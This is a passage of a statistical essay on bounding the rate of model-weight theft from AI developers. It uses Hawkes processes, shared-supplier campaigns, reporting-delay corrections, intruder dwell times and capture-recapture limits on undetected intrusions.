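λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ m × exp(−δ(t − Tᵢ))

The baseline λ₀ is the rate of spontaneous events, and the sum covers all past events. An event at time Tᵢ raises the rate by m, and this increase fades at speed δ. Each event directly causes n = m/δ more on average, where n is called the branching ratio. Those events cause others, so each spontaneous event leads to a cluster of 1/(1 − n) events on average, including itself. If n reaches 1, the clusters can grow without limit.

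*Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet, 2023) fitted this model to 2,528 attacks from 2021 in Hackmageddon, a public list of cyberattacks worldwide. The baseline was 2.7 attacks a day. Each attack raised the rate by 0.92 a day, with a δ of 1.5, which gives a branching ratio of 0.61. Taken literally, this means 61% of attacks resulted from earlier ones.

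But attacks also cluster when several groups exploit a newly published software flaw, even if none of the attacks causes another. The researchers therefore added the publication of flaws as an outside shock that raises the rate for a while. They tried three lists of flaws:

| Flaws included as outside shocks | Number in 2021 | Branching ratio | Average cluster size | Goodness-of-fit p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
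| None | 0 | 0.61 | 2.6 | Not given |
| Those linked to attacks in Hackmageddon | 128 | 0.58 | 2.4 | 0.048 |
| The US government's list of exploited flaws | 175 | 0.56 | 2.3 | 0.051 |
| The US national database, severity above 5 out of 10 | 17,829 | 0.36 | 1.6 | 0.17 |

With the largest list, the apparent contagion fell by almost half, and the fit easily passed a test that the fit with the shortest list failed. In a simulation with a true branching ratio of 0.71, leaving out the shocks produced an estimate of 1.04, which would wrongly imply that attacks could multiply without limit. The estimate of 0.36 may still be too high, because the model leaves out other common causes, such as one group attacking many targets in the same week.

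The model also tests for very brief effects. With δ at 1.5 per day, half of an attack's influence disappears within 11 hours, but the Mercor data apparently helped intruders weeks later. *Multivariate Hawkes process for cyber insurance* (Bessy-Roland, Boumezoued and Hillairet, 2020) models US data breaches and allows breaches of one type or target to raise the rate of others. Its model fit better when an event's influence did not start at full strength, which is closer to what we would expect if thieves need time to use what they have stolen.

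An intrusion can also make later ones less likely. OpenAI began introducing controls on newly released software packages after the Axios malware ran in its app-signing process. The TanStack malware later infected two employees' devices that had not yet received these controls, which would have blocked the download. In a standard Hawkes model, events can only raise the rate of later events, so the model can't represent this kind of learning.

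With only a handful of known compromises, we can't fit a Hawkes model to AI developers, but we can calculate how contagion would change the zero-event bound. Follow-up thefts require a first theft, so the probability of seeing no thefts depends only on the baseline rate λ₀, and its upper bound is still 0.15 thefts per firm-year. The total rate is λ₀/(1 − n), where n is the branching ratio. The upper bound on the total rate would be 0.23 thefts per firm-year if n were 0.36, and 0.38 if n were 0.61.

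### One campaign, several developers

Common-shock models explicitly represent campaigns that hit several firms at once. Zeller and Scherer (2024), in *Is accumulation risk in cyber methodically underestimated?*, distinguish weaknesses that affect a single company from those that many companies share, such as a common operating system or cloud provider. In their model, each firm has its own independent incidents and also some of the incidents that come from shared weaknesses.

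Suppose each of the five developers has a 10% chance of compromise in a year. The table compares three ways this could arise. In the first column, all compromises are independent. In the second, a campaign through a common supplier occurs in one year out of ten and has a 50% chance of compromising each developer, and each developer also faces a separate 5.3% risk. In the third, every compromise comes from a campaign that hits all five.

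| Chance in a year | Independent | About half the risk shared | All the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one developer compromised | 41% | 31% | 10% |
| Three or more compromised | 0.9% | 5.6% | 10% |
| All five compromised | 0.001% | 0.4% | 10% |

Every column has the same average of 0.5 compromised developers per year. Sharing concentrates the compromises in fewer years, so a year with at least one becomes less likely and a year with several becomes more likely. A government that assumes independence would therefore overestimate the risk of at least one frontier model reaching a rival state and underestimate the risk of several developers losing their secrets in the same year. For three or more developers, it would underestimate that risk by a factor of more than six.

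Poor record-keeping leads to the same underestimate. Zeller and Scherer show that insurers who log linked incidents as unrelated can still estimate each firm's risk correctly while underestimating the risk of joint losses. The link was easy to spot when attackers exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange in early 2021, because there were an estimated 60,000 victims within a few months and the press covered the attacks heavily. Flaws in Windows Print Spooler, a printing service, would be harder to trace because the damage may appear much later and in a different system. A useful incident record for AI developers would therefore include the route of each intrusion as well as the victim and the date.

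The 50% chance of reaching each developer is roughly in line with two recent campaigns. TanStack reached two of the five companies in the wide cohort. The Mercor breach may have affected three. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* reports that OpenAI kept its projects running while it checked whether its training data had been exposed. The earlier incident table doesn't include the Mercor breach. If the thieves took data belonging to all three companies, the breach would add three compromises to the table's broadest count.

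Two campaigns are weak support for any figure, and 50% is probably too high because campaigns that reach no AI developer rarely attract attention. Organisations that were exposed were also not necessarily compromised. The tampered LiteLLM versions were available for only about 40 minutes in March, and the security company CloudSEK estimated that 2,500 organisations were affected. But SC Media notes that CloudSEK had reconstructed who was exposed and that its figures need independent verification. Neither campaign is known to have reached model weights, so the chance of a shared route to the weights could be much lower.

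The chance of at least one compromise is lower in the table only because each developer's total risk is held at 10%. But a new shared supplier may add a way in without removing any of the old ones. If the campaigns in the middle column were added to an independent 10% risk, each developer's risk would rise to 14.5%. The chance of at least one compromise among the five would rise from 41% to 47%, and the chance of several at once would rise too.

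## How many past intrusions are still to be discovered?

Compromises become known only after a delay, because intruders hide and victims take time to tell anyone. Sangari and Dallal (2022), in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, cite the hotel company Marriott, whose 2014 breach became public only in 2018. The bounds so far don't account for this delay.

### Why recent counts fall while intrusions rise

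Suppose the number of intrusions grows from 100 to 120 to 150 over three years. Half of them come to light in the first year, 30% in the second and 20% in the third. At the end of the third year, the analyst has this record:

| Intrusions began in | Actual number | Found in first year | Found in second year | Found in third year | Known so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
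| Year 2 | 120 | 60 | 36 | Not yet | 96 |
| Year 3 | 150 | 75 | Not yet | Not yet | 75 |

The known count falls by a quarter while the actual number rises by half.

To correct this, let F(a) be the share of intrusions that become known within time a. The expected known count is the actual number multiplied by F(a), so

estimated actual number = known count / F(a)

Here F is 50% for the newest intrusions and 80% for those a year older. Dividing gives 75/0.5 = 150 and 96/0.8 = 120, which are the true numbers.

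F is hard to estimate. Of the 271 known intrusions, 185 were discovered in their first year, which suggests a share of 68% instead of 50%. That figure is too high because the newest intrusions are in the record only if they were discovered quickly.

The remedy is to estimate the share of intrusions with the longest delay first, then work towards the shortest. Only Year 1 is old enough to contain third-year discoveries, and they make up 20 of its 100 intrusions, so 80% surface within two years. The 96 known intrusions from Year 2 therefore imply a total of about 96/0.8 = 120. Years 1 and 2 are both old enough to contain second-year discoveries, which make up 66 of their estimated 220 intrusions, or 30%. That leaves 50% for the first year.

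### Corrections on real breach data

Sangari and Dallal used this inward calculation on US cyber incidents up to December 2018. They merged several databases and matched the victims to a list of about 55 million businesses, treating two entries for one company as the same event if the incident dates were within a week of each other. Suspiciously many events were dated 1 January. They took this to mean that only the year had been recorded, and left those events out when estimating delays.

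Because the delays changed over time, Sangari and Dallal repeated the calculation for two-year windows, moving forward a month at a time. They fitted a smooth curve to each window, combining an exponential distribution for events that surfaced quickly with a normal distribution for the rest. The exponential part held 8–18% of events, which they interpreted as the share that organisations discover right away. That interpretation fits the later windows poorly, because the average delay in the exponential part was under 60 days until early 2016 but reached around 140 days in early 2018.

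Sangari and Dallal divided the reported counts by the fitted shares, which turned an apparent decline since 2016 into a rise. To check the method, they predicted how many incidents would be known a year later by multiplying each count by F(a + 1 year)/F(a). In the example above, the 75 known intrusions from Year 3 would grow to 75 × 0.8/0.5 = 120.

Predictions from the 2017 data were close for older months but too low for recent ones. Predictions from the 2018 data were generally too high, except for the most recent months. The corrected counts rose in both cases, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than the size of the correction.

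A correction based on old delays becomes inaccurate when delays lengthen. Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency*, studied breaches that companies had reported to the attorneys general of eight US states. They analysed each state separately, using only years when reporting was compulsory, because a new law can raise the number of reports even if the number of intrusions stays the same. In Australia, for example, notifications rose by 712% in a year when a compulsory scheme replaced a voluntary one.

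At least 80% of the breaches came to light within a year and 90% within a year and a half. But the average delay grew from 2.8 quarters in early 2012 to 3.4 in late 2021 for larger breaches in California, and from 2.2 quarters in 2017 to 2.9 in 2021 for small breaches in Indiana. On average across the states, the share of breaches that companies reported in the quarter they occurred fell from over 30% in 2017 to under 15% in 2021.

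A change of that size can hide a doubling of intrusions. An analyst who has 15 reports from the latest quarter and assumes that companies report 30% of breaches that quickly will estimate 50 breaches. If the share has fallen to 15%, the estimate should be 100. After allowing for the changes, Avanzi and colleagues found that breaches had been fairly stable before 2020 and rose afterwards, although the raw counts showed a fall.

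Estimating the present total from incomplete reports is called nowcasting. *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (Xu, Sun and Zhao, 2024) does this for US data breaches from 2018 to 2023. (IBNR is an insurers' abbreviation for "incurred but not reported".) Its model uses a negative binomial distribution for the number of reports of breaches that occurred in a given month and were reported after a given number of months. This distribution allows for more variation than a Poisson distribution would, and its parameters change with both the month and the delay, so the model can also account for a trend in breaches. It gives a range as well as a single estimate.

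They fitted the model to breaches known by the end of 2022 and compared its predictions with what surfaced in 2023. They report results in dollars, counting each breach as $4.35 million. In numbers of breaches, the model predicted that 413 more from 2022 would come to light, and 372 did. Its root mean squared error was 3.0, compared with 26.1 for the chain-ladder method, a standard insurance technique that assumes every month's count grows in the same proportions. The best of the other methods had an error of 7.2.

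The exact numbers need some caution, because the paper gives a total of 859 incidents for all six years, while its dollar figures imply that 1,309 breaches from 2022 alone were already known by the end of that year. Xu and colleagues also excluded every breach that took more than 12 months to surface. This removes the slow discoveries that matter most for espionage, though it may be acceptable for an insurer setting aside money for the coming year.

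### Reducing the exposure when the count is zero

The count of known model-weight thefts is zero, so dividing it by F, the share expected to have been discovered so far, still gives zero. If one theft were known, the estimate could be too high. For example, if thefts took 393 days on average to surface, with exponentially distributed delays, about 7% would be known after 30 days, so a known theft that began a month ago would count as about 14 thefts.

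It works better to correct the exposure. Suppose thefts occur at rate λ, and one that began a years ago has probability F(a) of being known by now. Under the Poisson model, the known thefts from that time also follow a Poisson process, with the lower rate λF(a). Time long past counts almost in full. Last month hardly counts at all, because a theft then would probably still be hidden. For n firms that an analyst has observed for T years each, adding up the discounted time gives the effective exposure:

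effective exposure = n × ∫₀ᵀ F(a) da

Effective exposure replaces firm-years in each formula. The chance of no known thefts becomes exp(−λ × effective exposure), and the rule-of-three bound becomes 3 divided by the effective exposure. The Bayesian formulas are otherwise unchanged. A known theft counts as one theft, whatever its date.

Each firm loses exposure equal to the average delay, with any delay longer than T counted as T. For a four-year record, a theft that would take ten years to surface therefore reduces exposure by the same amount as one that would take four.

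The analyst still needs F for thefts of weights, but the earlier table of eight known events can't provide it, so the figures have to come from other companies. Seven of the eight events became public within about a month of starting, but six began in the 13 months before the table's end date, so those six could not have had delays longer than 13 months.

### How long intruders stay hidden

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, publishes the best-known figures on dwell time, the number of days an intruder is present before being detected. According to *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the median for Mandiant's 2025 investigations was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024 but down from 416 in 2011. For espionage cases, the median was 122 days.

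The espionage figure is more relevant to model weights, because a foreign intelligence service that had copied a frontier model would have no reason to tell the victim. The overall median includes many criminals who want their victims to notice them. In 14% of cases the attacker told the victim, usually through a ransom note, and the median dwell time in those cases was seven days. It was nine days when organisations found the intruder themselves and 25 days when an outsider, such as the police, warned them.

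Some spies stay undetected for much longer than 122 days. Suspected Chinese-linked hackers installed a hidden back door called BRICKSTORM at US law firms, technology companies and other organisations, often on network equipment that ordinary security software can't monitor. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the campaign, reports that the intruders went unnoticed for 393 days on average.

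That average may be too low because the start of an intrusion is hard to date. Yoder and colleagues found that many victims no longer had logs from the time the hackers got in. Organizations commonly keep logs for only 90 days, according to the executive edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). In several cases the hackers had removed the malware, and investigators found it only in backups.

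All these averages also leave out intrusions that nobody has found yet. When Google published its findings in September 2025, its researchers said a great many victims did not yet know they had been compromised, according to CyberScoop's *Brickstorm malware powering ‘next-level’ Chinese cyberespionage campaign*. Charles Carmakal of Mandiant expected organisations to find both active and past compromises once they started looking.

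The effect of this truncation depends on how the analyst groups the cases. If the true average delay were 393 days, an analyst who looked only at intrusions that began and surfaced within the past four years would find an average of about 266 days. Mandiant instead groups cases by the year of investigation, which avoids the bias if the number of intrusions is steady, because long-hidden intrusions from earlier years then appear in the right proportion. If the number is growing, recent intrusions with short delays are overrepresented. With exponentially distributed delays and growth of 25% a year, an observed average of 393 days would correspond to a true average of about 517. Observed delays in a young campaign are limited more strictly, since none can exceed the campaign's age.

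### The further wait for disclosure

Dwell time ends when someone detects the intrusion, but the analyst may not hear of it until much later. According to *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025), an incident appears in a database only after someone has detected, reported and recorded it. Companies have little incentive to report incidents because bad news may drive away customers and investors.

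The wait between discovery and disclosure lasted about two months for F5 and at least 15 months for the intrusion into OpenAI's messaging system. Avanzi and colleagues could not tell whether discovery or disclosure had become slower in their data, because most states publish no discovery dates. Mandiant's median dwell time, from intrusion to detection, fell from 101 days in 2017 to 21 in 2021. This hints that disclosure had slowed, but the evidence is weak because the two sources cover different kinds of intrusion.

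The breach laws behind the state data also cover personal information, not model weights. There is no comparable duty to disclose stolen weights, so the share of weight thefts that surface within a year is probably lower than the 80% found for breaches of personal information.

### The running example with delays

For the five stylised developers, if delays follow an exponential distribution with mean m, then

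F(a) = 1 − exp(−a/m)

effective exposure = 5 × [4 − m × (1 − exp(−4/m))]

The BRICKSTORM average of 393 days is 1.076 years, which gives 14.8 firm-years. An exponential distribution with the espionage median of 122 days has a mean of 122/ln 2 = 176 days, or 0.48 years, and gives 17.6. Most of the loss comes from the latest year:

| Year of the record | Firm-years observed | Effective, median 122 days | Effective, mean 393 days |
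|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Second | 5 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Third | 5 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Fourth | 5 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Total | 20 | 17.6 | 14.8 |

The 95% upper bound on the rate rises from 0.15 thefts per firm-year to 0.17 with the shorter delays and 0.20 with the longer ones. For one developer, the annual probabilities are 14%, 16% and 18%. These changes are modest compared with the effect of the prior. With the longer delays, which average 393 days, the average rate rises from 0.014 to 0.015 under the Gamma(1, 50) prior and from 0.067 to 0.081 under Gamma(2, 10).

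Disclosure lags raise the bound further. If each theft took 393 days on average to discover and exactly two more months to become public, the effective exposure would be about 13.9 firm-years and the bound 0.22. With a 15-month disclosure lag, as in the OpenAI case, the exposure would be 8.8 firm-years and the bound 0.34. A developer's own security team, or an official with access to its records, doesn't have to wait for disclosure and can draw a tighter bound from the same four years.

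The calculation also gives the chance that the clean record conceals a theft that will surface later. With the 393-day average, delays remove about 5.2 of the 20 firm-years, and any hidden thefts fall in that missing exposure. The earlier formula for thefts in a future period works here too, with the missing 5.2 firm-years as the period. The chance that at least one theft has already happened and is still undiscovered depends on the prior:

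| Prior | Median delay 122 days | Mean delay 393 days |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 12% | 26% |
| Jeffreys | 6% | 14% |
| Informative, Gamma(1, 50) | 3% | 8% |
| Informative, Gamma(2, 10) | 15% | 32% |

A government should therefore not conclude that a rival lacks a frontier model just because no theft has been publicly reported. Even the most optimistic of these analysts would put the chance of a hidden theft at a few per cent.

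### What if some delays are much longer?

Real dwell times have a heavier tail than an exponential distribution. Among Mandiant's 2025 cases, 5.8% lasted between one and five years and 0.2% lasted five years or more. If the cases followed an exponential distribution with a median of 14 days, fewer than one in ten million would last over a year.

A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the delay follows a normal distribution, fits better. With a median of 14 days and a standard deviation of 2 on the log scale, 5% of delays are longer than one year and 0.7% are longer than five. The table applies the same spread to the two espionage figures and adds a more pessimistic case, in which half of all thefts surface quickly and the other half take five years on average.

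| Assumed delays | Effective firm-years | 95% bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, median 122 days | 17.6 | 0.17 |
| Lognormal, median 122 days | 15.1 | 0.20 |
| Exponential, mean 393 days | 14.8 | 0.20 |
| Lognormal, mean 393 days | 17.1 | 0.18 |
| Half exponential with median 122 days, half exponential with mean five years | 11.9 | 0.25 |

A longer tail in the discovery delay lowers the effective exposure if the median stays fixed, but raises it if the mean stays fixed. The lognormal with a median of 122 days has a mean of about 900 days, so many thefts would stay hidden. Lengthening the tail while holding the mean at 393 days lowers the median delay to 53 days, because a few extreme cases account for much of the mean. Mandiant gives a median for espionage and Google gives a mean for BRICKSTORM, but neither figure is enough to estimate the effective exposure without the shape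 of the distribution.

If the average delay before discovery were 393 days for all thefts of weights, the shape of the distribution of delays would matter little. Each developer could lose at most 1.076 years of exposure, so the effective exposure could not fall below 14.6 firm-years and the upper bound could not rise above 0.21. The greater uncertainty is whether that average also holds for intrusions that investigators haven't found, since it comes from intrusions already discovered.

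Any statistical estimate of delays longer than those yet observed depends on an assumption about them. The inward calculation assumes that every event surfaces within the longest period in the data. Sangari and Dallal's smooth curve can extend further, but many curves fitted the observed delays about equally well and differed greatly beyond them. Sangari and Dallal chose among these curves partly by penalising those with many delays over ten years. Xu and colleagues left out delays over one year. Avanzi and colleagues extended their fitted pattern into the future.

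The assumption can greatly change the answer. Suppose half of all thefts surface after exponentially distributed delays averaging 393 days, and the other half take more than four years. In a four-year record, the known thefts would show the same pattern of dates and delays as if the slow half did not exist. But the effective exposure would be only 7.4 firm-years, and the bound would be 0.41. A longer record would eventually include the slow thefts, unless nobody ever found them.

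## What if the most capable intruders are rarely or never found?

Some thefts may never be discovered, because the intruders leave no evidence or destroy what they left before anyone looks. To allow for these, the analyst needs the detection probability q, the share of compromises that ever become known events.

### Known events reveal only a product

If thefts follow a Poisson process with rate λ and each independently becomes known with probability q, then known thefts follow a Poisson process with rate qλ. A rate of 0.1 known thefts per firm-year could come from 0.1 thefts per firm-year that all become known, 0.5 of which one in five becomes known, or 10 of which one in a hundred does. All three give every possible count of known thefts the same probability, so even unlimited records of known thefts couldn't distinguish them. In statistical terms, the product qλ is identified, because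 unlimited data would determine it, but λ and q separately are not.

Brennan, Bannick and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data*, point out that reported counts are always consistent with every event having been reported, in which case the true rate equals the reported rate. An analyst who divides known events by firm-years is assuming this, whether or not there is any reason to believe it.

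For the five stylised developers, the chance of a clean record is now exp(−qλE), so the rule of three becomes

λ = 3 / (qE)

This is the ordinary bound divided by q. The table applies it to the 20 firm-years and also shows the average rates for the two analysts with informative priors.

| Detection probability q | 95% bound on the rate | Annual probability at the bound | Average rate, Gamma(1, 50) | Average rate, Gamma(2, 10) |
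|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.15 | 14% | 0.014 | 0.067 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 26% | 0.017 | 0.100 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 53% | 0.019 | 0.143 |
| 5% | 3.0 | 95% | 0.020 | 0.182 |
| 1% | 15 | Almost 100% | 0.020 | 0.196 |

The bound grows without limit as q approaches zero. The two averages instead return to the analysts' starting values, 0.02 and 0.2, because a clean record is not evidence of safety when intrusions would go undetected anyway.

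Late discovery raises the bound further. With delays averaging 393 days, the 20 firm-years of observation are equivalent to only 14.8. If only 20% of thefts are ever discovered, the upper bound is 1.0 thefts per firm-year, or a 64% chance that a firm suffers at least one theft in a year.

Thefts that never become known also follow a Poisson process, with rate (1 − q)λ. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2018) uses this result to estimate unrecorded cases of tuberculosis. If q = 20%, the chance that the developers have already suffered at least one theft that will never become known is 23% under the Gamma(1, 50) prior and 78% under the Gamma(2, 10) prior.

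Differences between firms can sometimes be used to estimate q and λ separately. According to Brennan and colleagues, this requires either a characteristic that affects reporting but not the events, or advance knowledge of whether a characteristic makes reporting more or less likely. The number of security staff would not meet the first condition, because it should affect both detection and theft. Even with a suitable characteristic, there may not be enough data. In simulations with 50 observations, Brennan and colleagues could not tell whether reporting rose or fell with the characteristic that controlled it, however strong the true effect was.

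### When thieves destroy the evidence

Censoring is informative when the reason data are missing is related to what is being measured. Intruders who are good at stealing weights are probably also good at deleting logs, so the records most likely to be missing are those that would have shown a theft. The right censoring discussed earlier did not cause this problem because observation ended on a date unrelated to theft.

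Suppose an analyst follows 100 firms for two years, and each firm can suffer at most one theft. In the first year, 10 firms have a known theft. At the start of the second year, 30 of the other 90 lose their logs, so nobody can tell whether they have a theft after that. Of the 60 that still have logs, 6 have a theft in the second year. The table gives two explanations for this record.

| | Logs lost by accident | Logs often destroyed by thieves |
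|---|---|---|
| Known thefts, first year | 10 | 10 |
| Firms that lose their logs | 30 | 30 |
| Known thefts, second year | 6 | 6 |
| Hidden thefts, second year | 3 | 15 |
| All thefts | 19 | 31 |

If the losses were accidental, the 30 firms faced the same 10% risk as the other 60. If thieves had disabled the logging at half of them, 15 thefts are missing. The analyst sees the same figures either way, and can conclude from them alone only that between 16 and 46 firms had a theft.

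*A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) proves that this problem is general. The paper concerns animals that can die from several causes. We see when each animal dies and from what, but never how long it would have lived without that cause. For the firms, the two "causes" are a known theft and the loss of the logs.

For any set of data, the proof uses two rates at each moment among the firms still under observation, the rate at which they have known thefts and the rate at which they lose their logs. These rates determine everything in the record, so if thefts and log losses were independent but occurred at the same rates, the record would be the same. A model that assumes independence can therefore always fit the data, and Tsiatis warns that a good fit does not confirm the assumption.

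The error can be large. In Tsiatis's example, with the milder of two degrees of dependence, 37% of animals exposed to only one cause of death would survive to age 10, but an analyst who assumed independence would calculate 14%. The assumption exaggerates the danger in that example, because animals that escape one cause are at greater risk from the other, but it understates the danger where thieves destroy logs.

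*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) shows that measured characteristics can overcome Tsiatis's result under certain conditions. But the characteristics must affect the risks in a specified way, such as by multiplying each rate, so this approach replaces one untestable assumption with others that also need defending.

### Counting animals that are hard to catch

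Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate the size of an animal population. They trap, mark and release animals on several occasions, then use the number caught once, twice and so on to estimate how many they never caught. This works well if all the animals are equally easy to catch. But Link (2003) showed in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* that when some animals are harder to catch than others, very different population sizes can produce essentially the same data.

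Link's *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (2004) gives an example with six trapping occasions. In one population, the chance of catching an animal on each occasion is spread evenly between 0.9% and 76%. The other population has three kinds of animal, with chances of 16%, 45% and 69%. Among the animals caught at least once, both populations have exactly the same expected shares caught once, twice and so on up to six times. Yet if ecologists have caught 100 animals, they should estimate that they missed 22 in the first population and 15 in the second.

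Every animal in this example has at least a 5% chance of being caught at some point, but six occasions provide only six summary figures about how catchability varies, and only their sizes relative to one another. Many populations with different numbers of elusive animals share the same figures. In another of Link's examples, two common statistical curves for catchability produce data that could be told apart only with an enormous sample, yet one implies 83 missed animals for every 100 caught and the other implies 156.

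*Identifiability of Population Size from Capture-Recapture Data with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities* (Farcomeni and Tardella, 2009) argues that analysts can overcome the problem with a fuller likelihood, which also uses the total number of animals caught. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) explains why this achieves little: the analyst must estimate both the population size and the share missed from that total, which is a single data point. That total is most likely when no animals were missed, which is the same unhelpful answer as a theft rate of zero.

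### Estimating only what could have been seen

In *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016) propose estimating only the number of individuals whose chance of being recorded at least once exceeds a threshold, α, rather than the size of the whole population.

Their reason is that the hardest individuals to find cause most of the error. If p is an individual's chance of being recorded, each recorded individual stands for 1/p individuals in the population. Someone with a 1% chance stands for 100, so the estimate jumps whenever such a person happens to turn up. For a population of N, the mean squared error is

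N × (average of 1/p − 1)

If p, a person's chance of being recorded, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of 1/p is infinite, and so is the expected squared error. If everyone has p above α, the expected squared error is at most N × (1/α − 1), where N is the number of people. With 1,000 people and an α of 10%, that limit is 9,000, so the typical error is at most its square root, about 95. Real errors will be larger, because the formula assumes that the analyst knows p for everyone recorded.

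In simulations with 2,000 individuals and four lists, the preferred model had a typical error of 797 for the whole population. For the part above thresholds of 5% to 25%, the error was between 121 and 211. In most tests of standard models that assumed the wrong shape for the distribution of p, the 95% intervals never contained the true population size. For a well-known set of 68 trapped hares, earlier models had put the total between 76 and 92, with one interval reaching 153. The thresholded estimates were all around 80.

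The equivalent for AI developers is the rate of thefts by intruders whose thefts have at least a chance α of becoming known. A clean record bounds this rate at 0.15/α per firm-year, regardless of how often less detectable intruders steal. The bound is 0.30 thefts per firm-year when α is 50%, and 0.75 when α is 20%.

This bound is easier to defend than one on all thefts, but it leaves out every intruder below the threshold. Those may be the intelligence services that worry governments most. Someone must also judge which attackers are above the threshold, because the record doesn't show this. A report that gives the bound without the threshold would be misleading.

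### Three tiers of attacker

The table uses invented figures to divide thefts among three tiers of attacker. The two scenarios differ only in how often elite intelligence services steal weights.

| Attacker | Detection probability | Thefts per firm-year, elite thefts rare | Known thefts per firm-year | Thefts per firm-year, elite thefts common | Known thefts per firm-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
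| Criminals | 90% | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Most state hackers | 40% | 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| Elite services | 2% | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| Total | | 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.53 | 0.027 |

A developer's annual probability of theft is 4.9% if thefts by elite intruders are rare and 41% if they are common. But the chance of no known thefts in 20 firm-years is 71% in the first case and 58% in the second, so a clean record favours the first case by only 1.2 to 1.

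A record of several thousand firm-years would distinguish the scenarios if the analyst knew all three detection probabilities, but not if the probability of detecting elite services were uncertain. If elite thefts were common but only 0.08% of them ever became known, the rate of known thefts would be 0.0004, the same as if elite thefts were rare.

Known thefts also misrepresent who the thieves are. In the scenario where elite thefts are rare, criminals commit a fifth of all thefts but about half of the known ones. A developer that based its defences on known cases would spend too much to keep out criminals. The estimated rate of thefts with a detection probability of at least 40% is 0.03 per firm-year in both scenarios. That estimate is correct, but it can't be used to tell whether the total rate is 0.05 or 0.53.

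### Why comparing incident lists is not enough

Researchers often estimate unrecorded deaths from the overlap between lists of victims. *Counting the uncounted* (2026) does this for killings in Guatemala, and *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) does it for deaths in Gaza. With two lists, the simplest estimate is

total = (number on list A × number on list B) / number on both

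Suppose two databases of intrusions, A and B, each record 20 cases, with 10 in common. Half of the cases in B are also in A, which suggests that A contains half of all intrusions and that the total is 40.

The formula assumes that the lists are independent and that every case is equally likely to appear. Suppose there are 100 intrusions, 40 ordinary and 60 skilled, and each list has a 50% chance of recording any ordinary one and a 5% chance of recording any skilled one. On average, each list contains 23 cases and about 10 appear on both, giving an estimate of about 52. Both lists miss most of the skilled intrusions, so their overlap makes them look more complete than they are. *Probit Models for Capture–Recapture Data Subject to Imperfect Detection* (McClintock, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) calls such differences in detectability a common cause of underestimates.

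Databases that copy from the same news reports overlap even more, which lowers the estimate further. Failing to match records of the same incident raises it. In the example with 20 cases on each list, missing two of the ten matches would raise the estimate from 40 to 50. A careless analyst could easily fail to match the two accounts of outsiders using Anthropic's Mythos.

More lists help only if they record different things. With three lists, there are seven observable combinations, from appearing on one list to appearing on all three, but the number of cases on none of them is still unknown. Dulce Rubio and Kennedy (2024), in *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity*, use a weaker assumption than usual. They require only that, after allowing for measured characteristics, some of the lists are not arbitrarily dependent among cases that the remaining lists missed. They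 also calculate how the estimate changes if that assumption fails. But *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2021) proves that some assumption about the unseen cases is always necessary. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues conclude that analysts should not produce an estimate if they cannot justify such an assumption.

Estimates based on repeat reports have a similar limitation. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) uses duplicate reports of the same incident to estimate how often residents report problems. The first report shows that the incident exists, and the later ones are used to estimate the reporting rate, so an intrusion that nobody has reported adds nothing to the estimate. For stolen frontier weights, every public list is empty, and the overlap formula gives zero divided by zero.

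### Measuring detection directly

Organisers of planted intrusions know how many there were, so they can measure the share that defenders miss. In the 1990s the US Defense Information Systems Agency tested the Pentagon's unclassified systems by attacking them. GAO's *Computer Attacks at Department of Defense Pose Increasing Risks* (1996), a report by Congress's auditors, says that 65% of the attacks succeeded and that defenders detected and reported only about 1 in 150 of all attacks. Smith (1996), a mailing-list message about the report, says that defenders detected 4% of the successful attacks and reported 27% of those, so only about 1% of successful attacks were reported.

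Such a low figure makes any correction unreliable. Smith noted that 559 attacks were reported in a year, which implies nearly 84,000 attacks if 1 in 150 was reported, yet GAO estimated as many as 250,000. Smith could not find the source of the extra factor of three. These tests are also 30 years old, and frontier developers presumably watch their model weights more closely than the Pentagon watched its ordinary computers.

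But in a 2023 exercise, a team from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, broke into another federal agency through an unpatched web server without warning its defenders. The team reached some of the agency's most sensitive servers. SecurityWeek reports that the defenders still had not noticed after five months, when CISA told them. One exercise can't establish a detection rate, and the defenders might have found the team eventually.

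A developer could repeat such tests with dummy weights. If its security team found 12 of 20 planted thefts, the 95% confidence interval for detection would run from 36% to 81%. If it found none, the upper bound would be 14%. If it found all 20, the lower bound would be 86%, and dividing 0.15 by 0.86 would give a theft rate of at most 0.17 per firm-year. The 0.17 figure has only 90% confidence, because either of the two 95% bounds used to calculate it could be wrong.

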